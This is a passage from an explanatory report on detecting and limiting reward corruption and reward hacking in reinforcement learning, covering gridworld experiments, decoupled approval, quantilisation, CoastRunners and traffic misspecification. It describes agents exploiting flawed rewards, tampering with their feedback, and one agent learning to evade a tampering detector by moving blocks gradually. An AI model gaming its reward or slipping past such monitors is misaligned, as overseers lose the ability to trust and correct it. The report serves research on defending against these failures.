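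The regret is zero if at least one optimal policy avoids the corrupt states. In that case, the agent only has to stop overestimating the rewards of those states and does not need to know their true values. The corner in the simplified grid is an example, since an agent can maximize its true reward without going there.

This calculation covers the agent's performance once it has identified the corrupt states. It leaves out the reward lost while the agent explores.

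### Detection during training

The algorithm described so far takes the reward of every state as input, but an agent in training discovers rewards one state at a time. Mancuso and colleagues therefore also give an online version, which uses only the states the agent has visited and can run alongside any common reinforcement-learning algorithm. This version needs a stronger form of the ranking assumption because it computes scores from incomplete data.

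Suppose the agent in the simplified grid starts in the cell below the corner, reads 6, then moves up and reads 11. The two readings conflict, but each cell has one violation and a total of 4, so the agent can't tell which reading is false. If it then moves right and reads 7, the corner has two violations and the other cells have one each, which identifies the corner's reading as the false one.

The order of exploration affects how soon this happens. An agent that climbs the left-hand column from the bottom reads a reward of 6 in four cells before it reaches the corner. The corner's reading of 11 then conflicts with all four earlier readings, by a total of 10, and the agent can reject it on arrival. At that point the corner's true reward must lie between 5 and 7. A later visit to the cell on the corner's right raises the lower bound to 6.

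A false reward can also interfere with exploration. An agent that has seen only the corner and one other cell may prefer to stay where the reading is 11, and so never collect the evidence that the reading is false. The agent has to keep exploring to some extent, however high the current reading is.

### The experiments

Mancuso and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on two grids. The first learned from the true rewards and served as the baseline. The second learned from the observed rewards, including the false ones. The third also received the observed rewards but used the detection algorithm.

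The false reward in Corners is out of the way, and an optimal policy can ignore it. In the OnTheWay grid, the corrupt cells lie on the agent's route, so simply avoiding them does not work. The published drawing gives two cells in the middle of OnTheWay a true reward of 6, which is probably a misprint, because the Lipschitz condition and the reported return both require 8.

Agents trained in the ordinary way on the observed rewards reached a true return (the total true reward in an episode) of 48. Agents with detection reached 64, the maximum possible. Over eight steps, those returns average 6 and 8 points per step, and 6 is the true reward of the false corner.

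Agents that used detection learned more slowly, needing 1.81 times as many episodes as the baseline on Corners and 2.08 times as many on OnTheWay. The corrected rewards change whenever the agent reclassifies a state or tightens its bounds, which makes some of what it has learned about the value of nearby states out of date. This probably causes part of the delay. Roughly doubling the training time is a modest drawback in a 25-cell grid, where an agent can visit every cell many times. It is hard to tell from these results how much detection would slow learning in an environment too large to explore fully.

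The experiments confirm that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, including in the online setting, which is harder than the one in the exactness proof. They cannot show how often the assumptions hold elsewhere, because the researchers designed both grids, placed the false rewards and chose the distance.

### How much depends on the distance

Manhattan distance is a natural choice on a grid, but its scale matters. The table shows what happens to the simplified grid's false corner when each step counts as more than one unit.

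| Distance per step | Violations at corner | Total | Bounds on true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 17 | 6 to 7 | Detected |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 to 8 | Detected |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 9 | Detected |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 to 10 | Tied with a sound cell |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 to 11 | Missed |

A designer who thought true reward could change three times as fast as it does would still catch the false corner, though with much looser bounds. If the designer assumed it could change by five units per step, a reading of 11 would be compatible with everything around it.

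Choosing too small a distance causes the opposite problem. If each step counted as half a unit, the correct rewards of 6 and 7 in neighbouring columns would violate the condition. The algorithm would remove the corner and then keep removing uncorrupted cells until no conflicts remained.

An agent cannot safely estimate the scale from the observed rewards, because some of them are corrupt. In the simplified grid, the largest difference between neighbours is the 5-point jump beside the false corner, and setting the scale to fit that jump would make the corruption undetectable. A robust estimate, such as one that ignores the largest few jumps, might do better, but it would again rely on corruption being rare.

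### Real cliffs

True reward can also change abruptly. In the Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking*, a standard practice environment, an agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. A cliff occupies the ten cells between the start and the goal along the bottom row. The agent loses 1 point for each step, but 100 points for stepping off the cliff.

No two cells in this grid are more than 14 steps apart, so a difference of 99 points breaks the Lipschitz condition between every cliff cell and every non-cliff cell. Each cliff cell has 38 violations, and each non-cliff cell has 10. The algorithm would remove all ten cliff cells and then stop, because no violations would remain. It would then replace the penalty of 100 with the lower Lipschitz bound, a penalty of 2. This would erase the most important fact about the environment, the large penalty for entering the cliff, even though every reading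 was correct.

Counting each step as 99 units of distance would make the cliff acceptable, but it would also make a false reward of 98 next to a correct reward of −1 acceptable. Designers could instead place only the cliff cells far from the others in the embedding and leave the rest of the grid unchanged. This works only if they know in advance where the true reward jumps, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn from the reward.

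Maps also have cliffs of this kind. In the county data of Lu and colleagues, the iterative test ranked Los Angeles County first, followed by the counties that contain Chicago and Houston. These counties really do have far larger populations than their neighbors, so an algorithm that treats every spike as corruption would overwrite correct values.

Detection would also flag a goal as corrupt if the goal had a large reward and every other state had none, unless the distance measure allowed for that jump in reward. The agent would then have no reward to pursue.

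### When corrupt states outnumber sound ones

The ranking assumption also has a limit. In a 25-cell grid where every true reward is 0, some cells might falsely show a reward of 11. No two cells are more than eight steps apart, so every false cell conflicts with every accurate one, wherever they are.

With 12 false cells, each false cell has 13 violations and each sound cell has 12, so the algorithm removes the false cells and stops. With 13 false cells, the counts are reversed. The algorithm removes the 12 sound cells, finds no violations among the rest, and reports the sound cells as corrupt. In this extreme case, the algorithm amounts to a majority vote, like the one Everitt and colleagues proposed for combining reports from different states.

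Smaller errors conflict only with cells nearby, so a compact patch of them could win the vote in its own part of the grid.

The vote also depends on which states the designers include. If they represent a loophole as a hundred slightly different states and the rest of the environment as ten, the loophole has most of the votes. The designers could weight states to correct for this, but they would need to know which states were near-duplicates.

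With 25 cells there are only 300 pairs to compare, and a person can inspect the whole grid to check that the distance makes sense. A million states would produce about 500 billion pairs, so an agent would have to compare only a sample or only near neighbours. Checking the distance would be even harder. For answers written by a language model, the distance would have to come from an embedding, and nobody could confirm by inspection that answers close together there deserve similar rewards.

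## The same gridworld with a smooth corruption

Mancuso and colleagues' algorithm finds false rewards that are sharply higher than the rewards around them. This section changes their Corners grid so that the rewards rise gradually toward the false one. The changed grid is an illustration made for this report, not one of their experiments.

In Corners, true reward is 10 at the goal in the top-left corner and falls to 6 along the two far edges. The top-right corner falsely shows 11. The published grid also falsely shows 11 at the bottom left, but this version resets that cell to its true value of 6. Now suppose every cell shows either its true reward or 11 minus its distance in steps from the top-right corner, whichever is larger. The table gives the true reward in brackets wherever the reading is wrong.

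| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 9 | **9 (8)** | **10 (7)** | **11 (6)** |
| Row 2 | 9 | 9 | 8 | **9 (7)** | **10 (6)** |
| Row 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | **8 (7)** | **9 (6)** |
| Row 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | **8 (6)** |
| Row 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **7 (6)** |

Nine of the 25 cells have the wrong reward, with errors totaling 22 points, whereas the original spike was a single error of 5 points. Yet no pair of cells violates the Lipschitz condition. Checking adjacent cells is enough, because if no single step changes the reward by more than 1, k steps cannot change it by more than k. Every violation score is therefore zero, and the algorithm returns an empty list.

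The local difference from geostatistics does no better. It was 4.5 at the false corner when the error was a spike, but it is now 1, the same as at the genuine goal, so any threshold flags both peaks or neither.

An agent that trusts these readings prefers the corner to the goal. In an eight-step episode from the bottom-right cell, it walks up the right-hand side, reads 8, 9, 10 and 11, and stays in the corner. Its observed return is 82, but its true return is 48 out of a possible 64, the same as with the spike. The hill may even be easier to find than the spike, because each step towards the corner raises the reading by 1. With the spike, the agent reads 6 three times in a row before it reaches the corner.

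### Why no test on rewards and distances can find it

If the observed rewards satisfy the Lipschitz condition, they could all be true without contradicting anything the designers have assumed about true reward. A test that uses only the readings and the distances receives the same input whether the corner reading is corrupt or every reading is correct, so it must give the same answer in both cases. If it flags the corner reading when it is corrupt, it also flags it when it is correct. This applies to violation counts, kriging and any more sophisticated test that uses the same inputs and assumption.

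Smoothness does not even settle which side of the grid is wrong. The readings are the larger of two smooth surfaces, and either could be the true one:

| | Goal (top left) | Middle of top row | Corner (top right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| True reward if the right-hand hill is false | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| True reward if the left-hand hill is false | 7 | 9 | 11 |

In the long run, an agent that settles on the goal loses nothing in the first world and 4 points per step in the second. For an agent that settles on the corner, these losses are reversed. An agent that stays in the middle of the top row loses 2 points per step in both worlds. No policy can guarantee a smaller loss, because every cell's losses in the two worlds add up to at least 4. So a version of the mirror-world argument still holds when the true reward is assumed to be smooth.

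A test also cannot prove that the hill contains any errors, although it contains nine. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2012), in *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids*, study such tests with a "violation graph", which links every pair of points whose values conflict. Removing all the conflicts requires changing at least one value in each linked pair. Changing any set of points that includes at least one from each pair is enough, because those points can always be given values that satisfy the Lipschitz bounds with the rest. The minimum number of changes is therefore the size of the smallest such set, which is one for the spike and zero for the hill.

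Their work does help with large environments, where comparing every pair of states is impractical. On a grid with n dimensions and k cells along each side, their test needs a number of readings proportional to (n log k)/ε, where ε is the fraction of values that would have to change for the function to meet the condition. But the test always accepts functions that already meet the condition, including the hill.

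*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about people's choices. A user who mistakes half of all failures for successes experiences an option that works 40% of the time as if it worked 70% of the time. If this bias affects every option in the same way, the user's choices follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased user with better options. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user made them. Deliberately causing failures can reveal a user who discounts bad results because of confidence in the option, but it may not reveal a fixed bias.

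### A plateau with a visible edge

Some corruption is smooth in the middle and abrupt at the edge. Suppose every cell in a long row has a true reward of 6, but a run of 21 cells falsely shows 11. A false cell conflicts with a sound one only if they are fewer than five steps apart, so the 13 cells in the middle of the run have no violations. The table shows the cells around one edge of the run.

| | 4 out | 3 out | 2 out | 1 out | 1 in | 2 in | 3 in | 4 in |
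|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Observed reward | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Violations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Reward after the algorithm | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

The false and accurate cells have matching scores, which breaks the assumption that corrupt states rank higher. The algorithm removes two cells on each side of the edge and then stops, because the nearest remaining cells showing 6 and 11 are five steps apart. It then fills the gap using Lipschitz bounds, which turns the sharp edge into a gradual slope that it cannot detect. After it has treated both edges, 17 of the 21 false cells still show 11, and four cells that were accurate now have inflated rewards.

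The edge still shows a person where to look, but they can't tell from the readings whether the plateau is too high, the ground around it is too low, or the cliff is real.

### One trusted reading

Information from outside the observed reward can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose someone inspects the top-right corner of the smooth grid and finds that its true reward is 6. The Lipschitz condition then caps the true reward of a cell k steps away at 6 + k. The table compares this cap with the nine wrong readings.

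| Cell | Observed | True | Cap | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 5 | 11 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Row 1, column 4 | 10 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Row 2, column 5 | 10 | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| Row 1, column 3 | 9 | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Row 2, column 4 | 9 | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| Row 3, column 5 | 9 | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Row 3, column 4 | 8 | 7 | 9 | No |
| Row 4, column 5 | 8 | 6 | 9 | No |
| Row 5, column 5 | 7 | 6 | 10 | No |

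One reading exposes the corner and five of the other eight wrong cells. It raises no false alarms, because a correct reading cannot exceed its cap if the trusted value and the distance are right. The goal's reading of 10 exactly equals its cap.

The three remaining errors do little harm. The agent can use the trusted 6 for the corner and replace the other five exposed readings with lower Lipschitz bounds calculated from the cells that passed. Every best route under the corrected rewards then ends at the goal, with a true return of 63 or 64.

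The number of errors a trusted reading exposes depends on its location. A trusted 10 at the goal would expose none, because the corner could still be worth as much as 14. A trusted 6 halfway down the right-hand column would expose seven of the nine errors, one more than the reading at the corner. Mancuso and colleagues suggest asking a supervisor about whichever state would most reduce the bound on regret. This rule can't single out a state on the smooth grid, because the algorithm classifies every state as sound, so the upper and lower bounds coincide everywhere and the calculated regret is already zero. Checking the states with the highest observed reward would work better here, since the agent is heading there.

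*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) studies the general problem of combining a small set of verified data with a much larger unverified set. It points out that the unverified data cannot reduce the need for verified data unless we assume something about the unverified data. In the grid, we assume the Lipschitz condition, which lets us test 25 readings with one inspection. If the true reward changed abruptly, the same inspection could lead us to reject correct values.

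### Learning a state's reward from elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues use the term "decoupled reinforcement learning" for a setup in which the agent can receive a report about one state's reward while in another state. In state s, the agent receives a pair ⟨s′, R̂_s(s′)⟩, a randomly chosen state s′ and a report of its reward. The report is blank if nothing in s gives information about s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every report about a state other than the current one is blank.

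Their simplest example has two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. Each pair in the table lists the reward of state 1, then the reward of state 2.

| | Reports in state 1 | Reports in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled reports, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean that both states were corrupt, whereas with ordinary rewards either reading could be false.

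The general theorem allows for "safe" states, such as a laboratory, where the designers have made sure that every report is true or blank. It assumes that at most q of the other states give false reports and that the agent can travel between any two states. The agent can then learn every true reward in a finite expected time, provided that for each state s′ it can receive reports in either

- at least one safe state, or
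- more than 2q states of any kind.

The second condition is the majority vote from the shower example. Under the same conditions, the average regret per step of an agent that aims for true reward falls to zero. The theorem does not guarantee fast learning. Its proof uses a random walk, which gives an upper bound of about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps for a 25-tile grid with five actions. A sensible exploration strategy would need far fewer.

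Ordinary reinforcement learning meets these conditions only if there is no corruption. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a person occasionally gives a careful evaluation of a situation, can meet the first condition. For example, the robot can return to the laboratory and get a reliable evaluation of standing in the shower. Learning values from stories can meet the second, because an agent could hear stories about the same state in many different places.

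An agent that infers its goals by watching a person is less secure, because it mostly learns about states it could soon reach. Everitt and colleagues describe one that always misreads the person's actions in a certain state as a wish to stay there. Its observations also fit a real wish to stay, and the agent will stay if it considers that more likely than corruption.

On the smooth grid, the value of decoupling depends on the source of the error. If the nine corrupt cells distort only the reports the agent receives while in them, and every cell supplies reports about every other, the accurate reports from the 16 sound cells outnumber the distorted ones. But the hill might come from a supervisor who overrates the top-right part of the grid, much as human raters may overrate agreeable answers. The agent would then receive the same false report in all 25 cells. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge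 that corruption that is consistent everywhere looks the same as no corruption, and that human misjudgments probably need different assumptions.

### Separating the question from the action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to individual actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions, a and k, independently from its policy. It carries out a, asks a supervisor to rate k, and is trained only on that rating.

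Suppose working deserves a rating of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives next. An ordinary agent gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press. With decoupled approval, if the agent has just pressed the button, a question about working gets a rating of 11 and a question about pressing gets 10. If it has not, the ratings are 1 and 0. Working scores one point more in either case.

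In mathematical terms, let δ(s, k) be the honest rating and c the amount added by the state that follows a. The average training update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The gradient ∇log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. Its average is zero because the action probabilities add up to 1, so the last term vanishes. The split into two terms requires a and k to be independent. In ordinary training they are the same action, and c rewards the action that caused it.

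A constant added to every rating is the smoothest possible corruption, so no comparison between neighbours could detect it. Decoupled approval makes it harmless without detecting it. This guarantee fails for "self-aggrandising" actions, which raise only their own ratings. It also requires the supervisor's ratings to be accurate before they are corrupted, so it would not correct a biased supervisor.

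Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
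| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, with no way to tamper | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent could gain nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is a baseline for accidental disturbance. The approval agents in the table use a policy-gradient algorithm. A decoupled version of Q-learning tampered in 12% of episodes.

The detector's failure is relevant to spiky and smooth corruption because training against the detector selected for more gradual tampering. The detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples, and it caught all the tampering by an ordinary agent that was not in its training data. However, agents trained with the detector in place eventually learned to evade it. The ordinary agent had simply moved one block to the position it wanted. An agent trained against the detector instead spun between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected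 in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues criticise detection methods in general, including that of Mancuso and colleagues, on the grounds that any loophole in the detector leaves the agent with a reason to tamper.

### Choosing at random among good options

An agent with no outside information can still limit its losses by optimising less hard. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

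In the version analysed by Everitt and colleagues, the agent picks a random state with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Suppose at most q of the |S| states are corrupt, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most q / ((1 − δ)|S|), and any other choice has a true reward of at least δ. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives

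average regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

The limit is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.36 if one state in 25 is corrupt, and 0.84 if nine in 25 are. A smooth error weakens the guarantee simply because it affects more states.

The same thing happens on the smooth grid. With the original spike, five cells have readings of at least 9, and choosing among them at random gives an average true reward of 8.6. With the hill, ten cells have readings that high, but six of those readings are false, and the average true reward falls to 7.7. This is still better than the 6 an agent gets by choosing the highest reading.

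Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on their 25-tile grid with one, two and four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
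| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

All three thresholds admit only the goals and the corrupt tile. Choosing evenly among these tiles would average 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results with two and four goals are close to these averages, but those with one goal are lower, so the agents were probably not choosing evenly. Results also varied widely between runs because an agent that happened to settle on the corrupt tile earned almost nothing.

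Softmax Q-learning also chooses actions at random, favouring those with higher estimated value, but randomising over actions gives less protection than randomising over states. If 99 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state, a random action nearly always leads to the corrupt one. Quantilisation avoids this by choosing between the two states, but it has a similar weakness if the environment represents one loophole as many slightly different states.

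A related method is now used with models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines systems that generate many candidate actions and carry out the one with the highest predicted score. As the number of candidates grows, the chosen action is increasingly likely to have a predicted score that is too high. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

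*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyses a form of quantilisation that starts from human demonstrations. The agent ranks the demonstrations by observed reward and imitates a random one from the top fraction q. It therefore takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators did. If the demonstrators lose k points on average to flaws that the observed reward ignores, the agent loses at most k/q on average. The limit holds whether the errors are spiky or smooth, but only if the observed reward never underestimates performance.

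Carey tested this on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a flawed reward. Agents that maximised the flawed reward exploited it in all three. The hopping robot, for example, earned reward for leaning forward, so it leaned until it fell over. The quantilising agents earned more true reward than the maximisers in every case, but they beat imitation of all the demonstrations only with the hopping robot. In pinball, the one environment where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

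## A racing boat and simulated traffic

In a gridworld, each reward belongs to a cell, so it is clear which rewards to compare. In a racing game or a traffic simulator, designers could compare the rewards of single states, actions or whole runs. An error may be invisible in one comparison and obvious in another.

### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people would try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circuit to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

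Everitt and colleagues treat the reward on the loop as corrupt, with a high observed reward and a true reward of 0. This makes the lagoon seem similar to the shower, where a bad state also gets a high observed reward. But the shower breaks the robot's sensor, whereas each target in the lagoon gives the points that the game's rules specify.

Suppose every target is worth 1 point and open water is worth nothing. A boat that hits a target then gets 1 point more than it would at any nearby position, whether the target is in the lagoon or on the main course. A test that compares the reward at each position with the rewards nearby would flag both kinds of target or neither.

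A position may not have a single true reward. The designers might think that only the first hit on a target deserves a point, so the true reward would depend on what the boat has already done. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model that assigns rewards to states can also cover rewards for actions if it uses a larger set of states. Similarly, each state here could include the number of circuits the boat has completed.

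| Circuit of the lagoon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| True reward | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The corruption now has a definite location, as in Everitt and colleagues' model, but it is no easier to detect. The true reward drops after the first circuit while the observed reward stays the same, so neighbouring circuits have identical observed rewards.

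DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as an example of reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". In potential-based shaping, the designers give each state a potential Φ, such as the distance covered along the course, and a move from s to s′ earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

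where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Without discounting (γ = 1), these payments cancel around any closed loop, because the boat returns to the potential it started from. The targets pay 3 points per circuit and never take any back. The fault is therefore in the total for the circuit, even if every single payment looks reasonable.

### Comparing whole runs

Suppose a person who finishes the race scores 40 points, and the agent scores 48 by circling the lagoon 16 times. We can represent each run by the share of the course it completes. If people who stop a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way round score 10, 20 and 30, a run with no progress should score about 0. The circling run makes almost no progress but scores 48, so it is an extreme local outlier even though its score is not far above the 40 a person gets for finishing.

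The circling run stands out only because the embedding includes progress, which the original reward left out. If we represented each run only by the number of targets hit, the circling run would fit the pattern perfectly, with 48 points for 48 hits.

Whether circling looks like an outlier also depends on which runs it is compared with. Once the agent has learned to circle, nearly all its runs make no progress and score about 48, so they look alike. They stand out only against runs by people or by the agent before it found the lagoon. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback on whole episodes might have prevented the circling. Because the circling runs are so similar, a low rating on one could discourage many others.

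Researchers can also train a model to embed runs. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) did this for coding agents in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, but they needed examples already labelled as hacks.

### A traffic policy that blocks the ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied reward hacking in four larger environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated COVID epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid and a simulated patient with diabetes. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards. Some gave a legitimate aim too little weight, some replaced it with a different measure, and one measured it in only part of the environment.

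| Environment | Flaw in the observed reward | Did true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health cost too small | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
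| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In the best-known case, the agent controls self-driving cars that must join a highway from a ramp. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving. The designers want short commutes but reward the agent based on average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged their cars, which slowed highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the more numerous highway cars never had to slow down.

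An invented example shows how the two measures can diverge. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and each has 3 km to travel. If the ramp car does not merge, its commute counts as one hour.

| | Highway cars | Ramp car | Average speed | Average commute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp car merges | 25 m/s | 20 m/s | 24.8 m/s | 121 s |
| Ramp car stops | 30 m/s | 0 m/s | 28.6 m/s | 267 s |

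A stopped car can reduce the average speed only so far, but it adds to the average commute for as long as it waits.

Comparing traffic states would not reveal this error. With n cars, the average speed is

R̂ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n,

so changing one car's speed by 1 m/s changes the reward by only 1/n. Similar traffic always gets a similar reward, and the Lipschitz condition holds at any reasonable scale. A comparison of whole runs that included each car's waiting time would expose the stuck car. But designers who thought to measure waiting time could simply have put it in the reward.

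### Sudden drops in true reward

Pan and colleagues made their agents more capable in four ways: larger networks, longer training, more precise actions and better observations. More capable agents often had a higher observed reward and a lower true one. In four of the nine cases, true reward fell sharply once the network passed a certain size, a change Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the COVID simulation, for example, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals showed signs of strain. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it did political damage that the observed reward didn't include.

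These drops appear mainly between separately trained networks of different sizes, so they are not evidence of a sudden change within one training run. Pan and colleagues did vary training length in Riverraid, where true and observed reward first improved together, and then true reward declined.

True reward can drop sharply even when observed reward varies smoothly. In the smooth version of the Corners grid, the genuine goal is worth 10 and the false hill peaks in a corner whose true reward is 6. If we lower the hill until the corner's observed reward is 9.9, an agent that maximises long-run observed reward settles at the goal. If we then raise the hill by 0.2, the agent settles in the corner, and its true reward per step drops from 10 to 6. No observed reward has changed by more than 0.2, and neighbouring cells still have similar observed rewards.

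A change during training can also be abrupt for reasons unrelated to the embedding. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of an agent's runs exploit the reward. Suppose one run in a million exploits the reward at first, and each training step doubles the odds. The share is below 1% after 13 steps, above 50% after 20, and above 99% after 27. A steady advantage in observed reward is enough to produce this growth, whether or not the reward has a spike. *SimHack* also shows that the same initial policy can have very different onsets under different training recipes. Changing the learning rate, for instance, could move the onset without changing any rewards.

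Conversely, a spike can be present without any sudden change in training. The false corner in the original Corners grid is a spike from the first episode, but an agent that learns slowly might visit it only a little more often every hundred episodes, so its true reward would decline gradually. If the agent never found the corner, it would show no change.

A monitor that watches training therefore needs different evidence than a test that compares neighbours does. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests monitors that estimate when reward hacking begins from a language model's answers and visible scores during training. General-purpose coding agents often recognised the hacking but misjudged when it began. Some reacted too early to superficial cues, while others noticed only after the shortcut had become widespread.

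### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Because phase transitions give little warning, Pan and colleagues proposed an anomaly-detection task called Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards and left out ambiguous cases.

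The detectors run the unknown policy and pause at regular intervals. At each pause, they compare the probabilities that the two policies assign to possible actions in the current state. One measure is the Hellinger distance,

H(P, Q) = ½ ∫ (√p − √q)²,

where p and q are the two probability densities. It is 0 when the policies would act identically and 1 when their likely actions do not overlap. Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each distribution from the midpoint between them. A policy's anomaly score is either the mean of these distances over the run or their range, the largest minus the smallest.

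The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured locally | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed replaces commute | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
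| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector scores below 60% on at least one task. Both mean-based detectors score close to chance when speed replaces commute time, the case where agents block the ramp. The samples are also small. The bottleneck task has only three acceptable policies and nine problematic ones, which make 27 pairs, so reversing one pair would change a score by almost 4 percentage points.

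The COVID result probably reflects the timing of the restrictions. Suppose a problematic policy differs from the trusted one by 0.9 on five days out of 200 and by 0.1 on the rest, while a harmless policy differs by 0.2 every day. The mean distance is 0.12 for the problematic policy and 0.2 for the harmless one, so the harmless policy looks worse by the mean. The range is 0.8 for the problematic policy and 0 for the harmless one, so ranking by range gives the correct order.

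These detectors flag behaviour that is far from a trusted example and do not use the observed reward, so their scores do not show whether a local outlier test would succeed.

### Distance in actions and in states

Small differences in action can also lead to very different outcomes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) show this in *Correlated Proxies*, using the diabetes simulator. They swap Pan and colleagues' true and observed rewards, so that the true reward is the patient's health and the observed reward favours spending less on insulin. One policy gives slightly less insulin than a sensible base policy at each step, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A detector would probably miss this if it compared actions, but would easily find it if it compared glucose levels.

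Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They assume that observed and true reward have a positive correlation r under the base policy. In the traffic simulator this holds for ordinary human driving, where higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in the merge environment, but they sampled the behaviour of agents trained on average speed. Blocking the ramp breaks the usual link between speed and commute time, but human drivers rarely stop there indefinitely.

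Let ΔR̂ and ΔR be a new policy's gains over the base policy in observed and true reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

ΔR ≥ (1/r) · [ΔR̂ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

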